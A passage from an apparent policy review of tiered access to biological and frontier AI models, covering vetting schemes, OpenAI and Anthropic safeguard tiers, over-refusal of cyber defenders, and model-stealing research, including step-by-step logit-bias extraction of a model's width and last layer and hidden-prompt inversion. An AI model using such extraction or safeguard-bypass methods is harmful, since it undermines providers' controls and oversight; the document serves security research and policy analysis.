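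Even a correct rating may not last, because users who have the weights can change the model. Chan and colleagues describe how the developers of Evo 2, a general model of genomes, excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. Other researchers then fine-tuned it on 110 harmful human-infecting viruses, and the fine-tuned model had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. The framework would give the full version of a general, unvalidated model to anyone with a suitable affiliation. If a model of this type can gain higher-risk capabilities through fine-tuning, developers should base the tier for its weights on what users could turn it into as well as what it does at release.

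The fine-tuning depended on suitable data, which a second set of tiers could control. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, compares the framework with a proposal that Bloomfield, Black and colleagues published in *Science* in February 2026. The proposal would sort biological datasets into five levels by how much each could enable dangerous AI capabilities. The restrictions would fall mainly on new virology data, especially data that link a pathogen's genes to how it spreads, causes disease or evades immunity. They would do little about sequences that are already public, but they could keep the most informative new measurements away from people who hold the weights of a general model.

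### What the interviews can and can't show

Carter and Butchello built the framework from expert opinion. They began with six interviews with developers and funders who had set up or considered managed access. They then interviewed 15 more people, circulated a full draft and collected comments at a virtual workshop on 24 September 2025. This is a sensible way to find out whether people could operate the system. Many interviewees thought, for example, that registration and an affiliation check at level 2 could reduce risk without burdening users much. Several who had tried to judge the risk of their own tools said they did so ad hoc, with little guidance.

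Interviews can't show whether tiers reduce misuse, and no test has yet shown that they do. Such a test would be hard to run because serious biological misuse is rare and a provider may never learn of an attempt. The checks on applicants would be easier to study. Testers could apply under false identities to see how many got through, and providers could record how many genuine researchers were refused or gave up while applying. Without these figures, nobody can say how much security a video call adds to checking for an institutional email address.

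The agreement between the framework and the Global Risk Index does not independently support either, because Carter and Butchello adapted their misuse scenarios from the index, and two of the index's researchers, Toby Webster and Sana Zakaria, contributed to the framework.

The checks are poorly suited to stopping insiders, who can bypass verification and monitoring, as Chan and colleagues note. A scientist who intended harm but had a good position, real publications and a funded project would pass even the level 4 checks. The tiers can make access harder for outsiders and leave a record of who asked for what, but they can't establish what a trusted person intends.

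### Whether the checks are fair

Measures of legitimacy tend to favour people at established, wealthy institutions. A scientist at a well-known university has an official email address, a long list of publications and colleagues who can vouch for them. Someone equally competent at a new institute, a community laboratory or a poorly funded university may have none of these. Carter and Butchello raise this objection themselves, and several of their interviewees were particularly concerned about researchers in the Global South.

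Their most effective remedy is the API. Anyone can use it to access tools at levels 1 and 2, and anyone with an affiliation can use it for tools at level 3. Carter and Butchello expect relatively few tools to belong in the higher levels, so most researchers would rarely face a demanding check. A high price could still exclude some of them, so one participant stressed free or low-cost access for all legitimate users.

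The other remedies concern how providers make decisions. Providers can accept several kinds of evidence, including an explanation when the usual documents are missing, and one interviewee wanted a person rather than an automated system to judge the information. This would help the researcher at the little-known institute. But an impostor can also offer a plausible explanation, so a provider that accepts explanations more readily will admit more people it should refuse. A human reviewer may also trust familiar names, which would reproduce the bias the review was meant to correct. Carter and Butchello ask for transparent, consistently applied criteria but accept that the decisions will ultimately rest on the good faith of those who make them.

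These remedies are probably enough for API access up to level 3, but they are not enough for weights at levels 3 and 4, where a refusal can prevent a researcher from building on a tool and the decision depends most on the reviewer's judgement. The framework gives rejected applicants no right of appeal and does not require providers to publish whom they refuse. An appeal to somebody outside the organisation would help individuals, and publishing refusal rates by country and type of institution would show whether the bias persisted. Consulting more researchers from the places concerned might also help, since the participants Carter and Butchello name all work for organisations based in the United States or Europe, though some of these run international programmes.

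Some legitimate users may not want to be identified. One interviewee said that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. Others warned that users abroad might find it difficult to take part in a system run by the US government. More flexible criteria would not reassure these users, because they worry about what the organisation might do with their information.

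## Which platforms offer tiered access, and why few do

Several developers had set up tiers before the Nuclear Threat Initiative published its framework in January 2026, and Carter and Butchello describe four examples. Google DeepMind runs AlphaFold 3, its newer protein-structure model, for anyone, and lets people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and publishes a smaller version for academic research. Hugging Face lets developers require registration and a licence agreement before a download. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) use tiers to share sensitive data and tools from a study of whether AI can disguise dangerous sequences from DNA screening.

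The table compares these with Ginkgo, a biotechnology company that sells access to models, and with the tiers that OpenAI and Anthropic had for their general-purpose models in November 2026.

| Arrangement | What the provider withholds | Tiers | What users must show | Can the provider end access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Weights, from commercial users | Hosted use; download of weights | Nothing for hosted use; a non-commercial affiliation for weights | Hosted use only |
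| ESM3 | Weights of the API version | API; download of a smaller version | An academic research purpose, for the download | API only |
| Hugging Face gated downloads | Files, until the user meets the developer's conditions | Set by each developer | Registration and acceptance of a licence | Not for files already downloaded |
| Ginkgo's API | Weights of its proprietary models | None advertised | Payment; no vetting advertised | Yes |
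| Microsoft and IBBIS | Sensitive study data and tools | Several, by type of material | Eligibility for the tier requested | Not for copies already shared |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Weights; reduced refusals; specialised cyber models | Standard, Blue and Red | Identity or organisational details for Blue; a separately approved organisation for Red | Yes |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos | Weights; Mythos's looser safeguards | Fable for general use; Mythos for approved customers | Acceptance into a verification programme, for most uses of Mythos | Yes |

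### Gated downloads and tiered APIs

The last column depends on where the model runs. With a gated download, the provider checks people once, and then they hold the files. The provider can refuse them the next version but can't switch off their copy or see what they do with it.

With a tiered API, the provider can raise its requirements for people it has already approved. In 2026 OpenAI told individual members of Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, that they would lose access unless they met new security requirements, including a hardware security key, by 1 October. DeepMind could not impose a new condition on scientists who already have AlphaFold 3's weights, except through whatever licence they accepted.

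AlphaFold 3 combines the two methods. Its terms happen to match level 2 of the framework, which lets anyone use the API and gives people with a suitable affiliation the full model. But DeepMind divides users by whether they are commercial, which is a poor guide to risk. A drug company's scientists cannot download the weights however trustworthy they are, and an academic affiliation shows little about what somebody plans to do. Carter and Butchello say that companies often consider security and misuse as well as commercial interests in these decisions, so DeepMind may have done the same.

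EvolutionaryScale gives its two groups different models. The open one is smaller, as the first public versions of GPT-2 were. It also has a more precise restriction, since its developers left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Anyone with the weights can still fine-tune the model on similar sequences, as other researchers did with Evo 2.

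Commercial hosts control access to their models but do not necessarily use that control to reduce biological risk. In October 2025, Ginkgo's *Model API* advertised access to models trained on the company's own protein and DNA databases, from $0.17 per million tokens. Customers could "get started in minutes" and submit thousands of sequences in a single call. Carter and Butchello suggest extra checks for high-volume users, but Ginkgo used high volume as a selling point. Ginkgo also hosted ESM-2, an open protein model that customers could download themselves if Ginkgo refused them access.

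Other companies, including Neurosnap and Tamarind Bio, sell biological tools with easier interfaces. Carter and Butchello note that these companies did not build their platforms to reduce biosecurity risks, although their access practices may partly do so. A paying customer usually leaves a name and a billing record, which would help an investigator but would not show that the work is legitimate.

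### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August 2026, a few weeks after safeguards on commercial APIs blocked Hugging Face's analysis of its own breach. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many other defenders also faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI had also just delayed GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities.

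The expanded programme has two tiers above standard access. At launch, Daybreak Blue removed the outer filters that screen cybersecurity requests but left the model's refusal training in place. Daybreak Red added models that OpenAI had trained specifically for cybersecurity work.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. Blue made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, which completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model available under Red, completed 95.0%.

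The gap in skill between the two models is much smaller. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol, was better at turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. But Sol scored higher at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, and did best in the standard version of a harder exploitation test. Ordinary customers can therefore use a model with much of the ability that OpenAI reserves for Red, and the tiers protect that ability only as long as the safeguards work.

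OpenAI has set stricter rules for its newer models. At the end of November, its help page listed standard safeguards for Astra under both standard access and Blue, except that Blue users whose organisation also had Red approval could get fewer refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself. GPT-6 Cyber needed a further approval, and customers could reach it through the API only from approved network addresses.

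These rules can change quickly. On 21 November OpenAI still limited reduced refusals on Astra to Red customers, so it added the exception for Blue users within the next nine days. Providers can easily adjust a hosted service, but such changes make it hard for customers to plan around the rules.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and use a hardware key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Organisations may have to describe their security work and the systems they intend to use. Both must switch Daybreak on to get reduced refusals from the newer models, and they are not allowed to extend it to their customers.

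OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security company can demonstrate this more easily than a competent administrator at a small hospital, so the criterion may favour established organisations, as interviewees feared would happen in biology.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Its *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic made Fable generally available but offered Mythos only through its trusted access programmes, according to the announcement quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

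When Fable's safeguards block a request, the user may still get an answer from a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5, the first version, passed certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Opus 4.8 still answers blocked cybersecurity requests, while the newer Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests.

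With this handover, a legitimate user whose request is blocked by mistake still gets an answer, though a weaker one. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which matters more than the drop in blocks, since a company can reduce blocks simply by letting more dangerous requests through.

Anthropic first offered Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By November, organisations could apply for access through a verification programme for cybersecurity or one for the life sciences. Help Net Security notes that enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme could also use Mythos 5.2 within Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether the customer fixes them. For these customers, Anthropic limits the task instead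 of vetting them for open-ended use.

Fable and Mythos share a model, so anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards may reach abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted customers. The US government's export-control order in June followed a report of a way around Fable's cyber safeguards.

Anthropic also requires records of use. In June it announced that it would keep all customers' prompts and responses on Mythos and Fable for 30 days to look for attacks. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that in November it let business customers keep this material on their own cloud services. The customer holds the encryption keys, and Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data. If the software finds a possible attack, it alerts both Anthropic and the customer, but Anthropic cannot read the exchange that triggered the alert. This gives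 honest customers more privacy and still helps them notice an intruder. It is weaker when the customer is the attacker, because the customer decides what to do about the alert.

### Access for outside researchers

Safety researchers often need access to a model that ordinary customers do not have. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) developed a taxonomy of system access by reviewing earlier research and interviewing AI researchers. They found that a lack of access to relevant models often limits research, but that needs vary greatly between fields. They therefore recommended that providers offer a research API giving outside researchers the minimum access their work requires.

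A study of biased answers may need only many answers at a low price. A study of how further training weakens refusals requires fine-tuning. Finding what causes a behaviour inside the network requires its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer.

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined programmes at OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection. Many of the companies' APIs let researchers collect answers and fine-tune models, and some companies subsidised the cost. But researchers often could not use base models (models before a developer trains them to act as assistants) or examine the filters around a model. A researcher who cannot examine the filters may not know whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. Poor information about model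 versions also made experiments hard to repeat.

The companies had considerable power over the people studying them. They chose which researchers to admit, so they could favour work that matched their priorities or threatened their business less. They could also suspend an account for the kind of probing that safety testing requires, and few had an adequate appeals process. Harrington and Vermeulen wanted policymakers to create a programme with an independent mediator.

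By 2026 some specialist organisations were testing models before release, but the companies still decided which organisations got access. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI, the UK body, out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. AISI was again among the testers for Mythos 5.2 in November, as was METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models. The commentator thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had received an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. Testers can learn a great deal from such access, but the public cannot count on their scrutiny if a company can exclude them from testing its next model.

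Deeper access also exposes more of the model. A base model may answer requests that the public version refuses, and richer outputs can reveal hidden parameters. Shevlane leaves open whether researchers could safely study individual neurons or only the activity of whole layers. He suggests reserving deeper access for approved researchers who agree not to share information that would help someone recreate the model. He also suggests that governments could require developers to allow a minimum level of outside study.

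An agreement may deter a researcher with a reputation to lose, but it doesn't protect the weights if a thief breaks into the researcher's computer. A research API reduces that risk by keeping the weights on the provider's machines and sending back only measurements.

### Counting the restricted models

Epoch AI has compiled a database of 1,196 AI models in biology released since about September 2024, including the leading general-purpose language models. About 45 of them (3.8%) are available only through an API. About 23% have open weights, and 3.2% have at least one documented safeguard.

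These figures show that restrictions of any kind are rare, but not exactly how many models have tiered access. The API-only group can include models offered to everyone on the same terms, and it would exclude AlphaFold 3, which has tiers but which some users can download. A model can also count as having a safeguard because its developer filtered the training data.

The averages also combine two very different groups. Of the leading language models, 95% have safeguards, and 62% of those with safeguards restrict access in some way. Only 1.4% of all the other models, or roughly 17, have any safeguard. Most of these 17 rely on additional training after the main run, and about a third on filtered training data. Few specialised biological tools therefore restrict access, but most leading language models do, if any kind of restriction counts and not only tiered access.

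The count probably misses some restrictions. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the information from published papers. Staff checked every entry that reported a safeguard, which removes false claims but does not find safeguards that a paper leaves out. The database also has little information on tools that drug and biotechnology companies keep private. Safeguards would be common among biological tools only if these omissions were very large.

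Epoch AI's earlier count, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, similarly found safeguards on fewer than 3% of models, with more on the most capable ones. The newer database covers additional categories, so the small difference between the two counts doesn't show that safeguards have become more common.

The share of models with open weights also understates how many are effectively open. About 46% of models have public training data and 28% have public training code. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Withholding the weights of a model that size gives little protection if its training code and data are both public.

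### What makes tiers hard to run

Universities produce most of the models in the database, and many universities lack the staff and money to run an access system. Carter and Butchello's six case studies show what such a system involves. All six organisations had already restricted access or were actively considering it, so the cases are more informative about the difficulties willing organisations face than about developers who never considered restrictions.

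One was a small international organisation with a tool for testing DNA screening against disguised sequences. The organisation planned to verify applicants' identities and ties to the life sciences, ask why they wanted the material, and have them sign an agreement that depended on what they requested. Each application would take staff time, and the agreements and export-control questions might require lawyers.

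One foundation shares datasets for training biological AI tools. It mostly worked with people it already knew, so it avoided the cost of vetting, but it spent heavily on legal fees because its contributors needed different licence terms. It also had ongoing hosting costs and worried about legal liability. Standard licences would help organisations like this one, but none exist for biological AI tools.

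US national laboratories had fewer of these problems. They were confident they had the computers, the lawyers and the procedures for checking users. Academic developers often have none of these, and even a simple registration system can lapse when the person who runs it leaves.

Even organizations with money can struggle to decide what to restrict. One funder had consulted biosecurity experts and evaluated its resources in detail, but still had no final access policy, partly because it lacked guidance on which restrictions suited which risks. A national laboratory with a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States found the decision easy because its government sponsor told it to restrict the model. The laboratory said the choice would otherwise have been much harder.

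That laboratory's restrictions had other drawbacks. Its staff run the model themselves and brief government agencies on the results. The model's heavy computing requirements limit how often they can do this. Few journals will publish results from a model that readers cannot obtain.

Most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to make data and tools openly available, so a scientist who restricts a tool may lose a publication as well as paying for the restrictions. Several organisations had to negotiate with publishers over what they could hold back. *Science* published the Microsoft study even though some of its material is available only through tiered access, so a leading journal can accept such an arrangement. But an academic laboratory has less reason to attempt one if it has to negotiate the terms from scratch.

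International projects face further difficulties. One collaboration on vaccine development expected to vet users from all over the world. Some of its models might include human genetic data or fall under export controls, and different rules apply to each. A US national laboratory could afford to host such tools, but scientists abroad might not trust it or be able to use its service. The organisations best equipped to run a platform may therefore not suit the users who need it most.

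### A shared host

The independent hub that Shevlane proposed in 2022 would also reduce these costs. He called it "GitHub for structured access", after the website where programmers share code, and wanted it to decide who could use each model and monitor whether they followed the rules. A small laboratory would no longer need its own servers or reviewers, and applicants would face consistent standards.

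Carter and Butchello also favour shared platforms and describe two kinds. In the first, a funder or research network could host tools for people it already knows, treating their membership or grants as evidence of legitimacy. This suits higher-risk tools, for which the host needs detailed information about each project. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own biological AI tools. The second kind, an independent platform open to a wider public, would suit lower-risk tools because it could offer many similar ones side by side without examining every user closely.

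Either kind would be expensive, because the host would have to pay for computing, building APIs, maintaining software and helping users. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. Sharing a platform would reduce each developer's costs, but somebody would still have to pay for it after the initial grant ran out.

A central host would also concentrate risk, since one break-in could expose many developers' models and one poor decision about a user could affect all of them. Distrust between countries would remain. Several regional hosts with common standards might be more acceptable, but they would save less.

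Developers would also need a reason to join, since they can already publish their weights at little cost. Many of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought an easy-to-use API would attract developers, and some wanted the platform to give reviewers full access to a model when necessary. Journals and funders could add a stronger incentive by accepting tiered access as meeting their openness rules, which would let scientists restrict a risky tool and still publish the work.

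## What answers reveal about hidden parameters and training data

Access rules control who may query a model, but every answer an approved user receives depends on the model's weights. Someone who collects enough answers can try to work out some or all of the weights, or can use distillation to get a model that gives similar answers. A good imitation may not share a single weight with the original, so it does not show that anyone has recovered the weights. Recovering a large model's exact weights is harder than imitating it, but for some simple models exact recovery takes only school algebra.

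### Solving for a simple model

Logistic regression is a common way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The model multiplies each feature (a number describing the borrower) by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With *d* features *x*₁ to *x*_d, weights *w*₁ to *w*_d and a constant *β*, the probability is

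*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *β*)))

The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Taking their logarithm undoes the exponential:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *β*

The caller chose the features and received *p*, so each answer gives a linear equation in the *d* weights and the constant. The caller can find them all with *d* + 1 well-chosen queries.

Suppose a lender's model has two features, with hidden weights of 1.5 and −2 and a hidden constant of −1. Three queries reveal everything:

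| Query (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the caller learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | *β* = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | *w*₁ = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0474 | −3.0 | *w*₂ = −3 + 1 = −2 |

The caller can now work out the lender's answer for any applicant without paying for another query. For the features (2, 1), the log-odds are 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so the model would return 50%. The caller does have to choose the queries well, because three queries with *x*₂ = 0 would reveal nothing about *w*₂. If the lender rounded its answers to whole percentages, the caller would get weights of about 1.48 and −1.95, which are close but not exact.

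In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method on models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's machine-learning service. One model sorted handwritten digits into ten classes using 64 features. It had 64 weights and a constant for each class, or 650 parameters, and the attack took 650 queries, 70 seconds and $0.07. A model that predicted people's incomes took 1,485 queries and $0.15, partly because Amazon grouped numerical inputs into bins and the attackers had to find the edges of the bins. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

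The method does not work on decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the input until they reach an endpoint, or leaf, that holds the answer. But BigML, another commercial service, returned a confidence value with each answer, and Tramèr and colleagues used it to recognise which leaf an input had reached. They changed one feature of the input at a time and noted when the leaf changed, which revealed the tests. Extracting a tree with 26 leaves took 1,150 queries and less than 11 minutes.

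The number of queries needed to copy a model depended on the model's size, not on the amount of training data. A customer could therefore pay a service to train a model on a huge dataset, extract the model cheaply and stop paying for predictions. Extraction was harder when the service returned only the chosen class, without a probability. Tramèr and colleagues still copied several types of model this way, using up to 100 times as many queries, and the copies matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

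### Why the method does not scale to large networks

The same researchers also copied a small neural network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters. After 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. Because the equations for a neural network are not linear, the researchers had to search for parameters that fitted the answers. Such a search can find different parameters that behave almost identically, so the attack came closer to imitating the network than to recovering its parameters.

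*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work came much nearer to exact recovery for networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. The network's output therefore changes at a steady rate until a neuron switches on or off, when the rate jumps. In 2019 Milli and colleagues showed that someone who can measure these rates can reconstruct a two-layer network almost bit for bit. In 2020 Jagielski and colleagues estimated the rates from answers alone by comparing inputs that differed very slightly. Others have since extended the approach to deeper networks, but these are still tiny, with three layers and 100 neurons, for example.

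They list several reasons why this does not work on a commercial language model. The model takes tokens as input, so a caller cannot change a word by a millionth. It uses functions other than ReLUs and has components, such as attention, that the methods cannot handle. It is also orders of magnitude larger, and its API returns numbers of limited precision.

### How outputs reveal a language model's width

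Carlini and colleagues started with the network's last layer. To choose the next token, a language model first reduces the text so far to a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden vector, where *h* is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix **W**, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce one logit per token. In the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open-weight model from Meta, the width is 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. All 32,000 logits depend on the same 8,192 numbers, so they cannot vary independently.

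A toy model with four tokens and a width of 2 shows the effect. The table gives its hidden matrix and the logits it produces from the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1).

| Token | Row of **W** (hidden) | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third answer equals the second minus the first. Any further answer is also a combination of the first two, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. A caller who collects many answers as the columns of a matrix, and finds that its rank (the number of independent columns) stops rising at 2, knows that the width is 2.

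With a real model, rounding errors mean that no answer is an exact combination of the others, so the caller calculates singular values, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. For one open-weight model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047. For the smallest GPT-2, whose width is 768, they got 757 and found that the model effectively uses only that many dimensions.

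The same answers reveal much of **W**. In the toy example, the first two answers form a 4 × 2 matrix, which is **W** multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. If a caller used this matrix as the last layer, the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) would give exactly the same three answers. The caller could not tell which matrix is the original by collecting more answers. In general, a caller can recover **W** only up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

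In many models, a normalisation step just before the last layer reduces this uncertainty. It scales every hidden vector to the same length, so they all lie on a sphere, which **W** then stretches into an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid leaves only a rotation unknown, as Khilar explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026). No set of logits can determine the rotation, because the earlier layers could cancel it out by rotating the hidden vector the other way. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) treats the ellipsoid as a signature that identifies the model that produced a set of outputs.

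### What researchers recovered from OpenAI in 2024

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned a full set of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but callers could use its logit_bias setting to push any token into the top five and see its log-probability. Subtracting the bias and a reference token's log-probability from that value gave the difference between the two tokens' logits. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave all the logits, up to a shared constant that does not affect the model's probabilities.

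With OpenAI's permission, the team tried this on five models available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that every width was exactly right.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
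| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. They did not extract the last layers of the other three models, to protect the weights. After they accounted for the unknown *h* × *h* matrix, the extracted layers were almost identical to the real ones.

This was the first precise information that anyone had taken from a deployed transformer (the type of network behind most language models), but it covered only a small part of the model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, for example, the last layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning it. The width is more informative because it usually rises with the model's total size, which companies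 often keep secret.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta discovered the same weakness independently (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024). In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and they estimated that such an attack would cost under $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They nevertheless estimated the width at 4,096, reasoning that widths are usually powers of two and that faulty outputs would inflate the reading. From this they guessed that the model used about seven billion parameters for each token.

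That estimate is less certain than the results OpenAI confirmed. The raw measurement was at least 12% higher than the published figure, and OpenAI did not always use powers of two, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. The total number of parameters is even less certain, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

The two teams disagreed about what providers should do. Finlayson and colleagues thought customers could benefit from the leak and saw no need for providers to change their APIs. A model's set of possible outputs changes when its last layer changes, so customers could use that set to detect an unannounced update or a reseller serving the wrong model. Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness to the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

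Withholding log-probabilities makes the attack take more queries but does not prevent it. A caller can still raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, which reveals how far its logit was below the top one. Carlini and colleagues' best method of this kind used 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available. Removing the bias setting as well would be more effective, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But developers use the setting for legitimate purposes, such as blocking unwanted words.

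### What APIs reveal now

Papers differ on what APIs currently allow. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API as offering both the bias setting and the log-probability of the most likely token. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major models no longer accept the specific queries Carlini and colleagues used. Both may be correct, because the settings vary by model. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) surveys API documentation and lists up to 20 log-probabilities per token for GPT-4 and Gemini, five for Microsoft's Azure service, and none for Claude or GPT-5. Callers also had no control over how GPT-5 picked tokens.

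Adding random noise to the logits would also interfere with the attack. In Khilar's test on a toy model with a width of 64, the error in the recovered last layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the width could still be recovered even when the noise was as large as the logits. A provider that wanted to hide its model's width might therefore have to add enough noise to make the log-probabilities much less useful to honest customers.

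Log-probabilities can also leak information about the input. A developer may want to keep an application's instructions to the model private, but those instructions affect the probability of every next token. *Better Language Model Inversion* aims to reconstruct such hidden prompts. The low rank of the outputs helps, because a caller who knows the log-probabilities of about *h* suitable tokens can calculate all the others.

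*What do your logits know?* (2026) tested whether the scores of a model's most likely tokens contained information about the input that the query had not asked for. With only the top 20 scores and as few as 100 training examples, a simple classifier could predict some of these details better than chance, though that is a low bar. A provider can withhold these scores by returning only text, but callers can still observe response times. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, describe attacks that use response times to infer what other customers sent to the same machines.

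### How many answers would carry a whole model

Nobody has recovered a large language model's weights from its answers. A rough calculation shows how much traffic this would take even if every answer carried as much information as possible. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights, or 12.5 trillion bits, can stand in for those of a hosted model of similar size. The calculation assumes that:

- the caller wants an exact copy of the file, which cannot be compressed;
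- the caller knows nothing about the weights in advance;
- the API returns only text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (about the size of GPT-4's);
- every token carries as much new information about the weights as it can.

A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. The number of tokens needed is therefore

12.5 × 10¹² / 16.6 ≈ 7.5 × 10¹¹

This is 750 billion tokens, or 750 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. At one answer per second, collecting them would take about 24 years. If the API also returned 20 log-probabilities with each token, each accurate to 23 bits (the best precision Carlini and colleagues achieved), the limit would rise to about 790 bits per token, and the caller would need about 16 million answers.

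The volume of traffic alone would not make theft impossible, since a thousand accounts in parallel could collect 750 million answers in nine days. A greater obstacle is that real answers carry far less information than the calculation allows, because anyone with another language model can predict most of the words. If each token carried one bit of new information, the caller would need 12.5 billion answers, and would still need a way to turn them into weights.

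Small models, including most biological ones, have less protection. A model with 100 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 billion bits. If it designs proteins from the 20 standard amino acids, each position in its output can carry up to 4.3 bits, so about 370,000 sequences of 1,000 amino acids could in principle contain the whole model. A platform built for bulk requests, like Ginkgo's, could deliver that many quickly. The main obstacle would be that nobody has a method for recovering the parameters from the sequences.

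For large models, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the weights below the last layer, because those layers are not linear. Khilar suggests that part of the difficulty is inherent, since different weights can produce identical outputs. In one toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in a hidden matrix could change without affecting any answer. That proportion follows from Khilar's choice to let the inputs vary in only 8 of 64 dimensions, so it is not an estimate of how much of a real model is similarly hidden.

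Parameters that never affect an answer would not matter much to a thief. Anyone who wants a working model needs only weights that behave the same way, and an approximate copy may be good enough. The calculation does not show how many answers it would take to make such a copy. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether attacks like theirs are any more dangerous than distillation.

### Recovering the training data

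For a few types of model, recovering the parameters also exposes the training data. Kernel logistic regression, a less common relative of the lender's model, keeps some of its training examples as part of the model. Tramèr and colleagues built one that stored 20 images of handwritten digits. When they solved for its parameters, they recovered images that clearly resembled the originals.

Researchers used 41,216 queries to copy a face-recognition model trained on pictures of 40 people. With the copy, they could reconstruct a recognisable face for each person. An earlier method that queried the original model directly would have needed about 800,000 queries.

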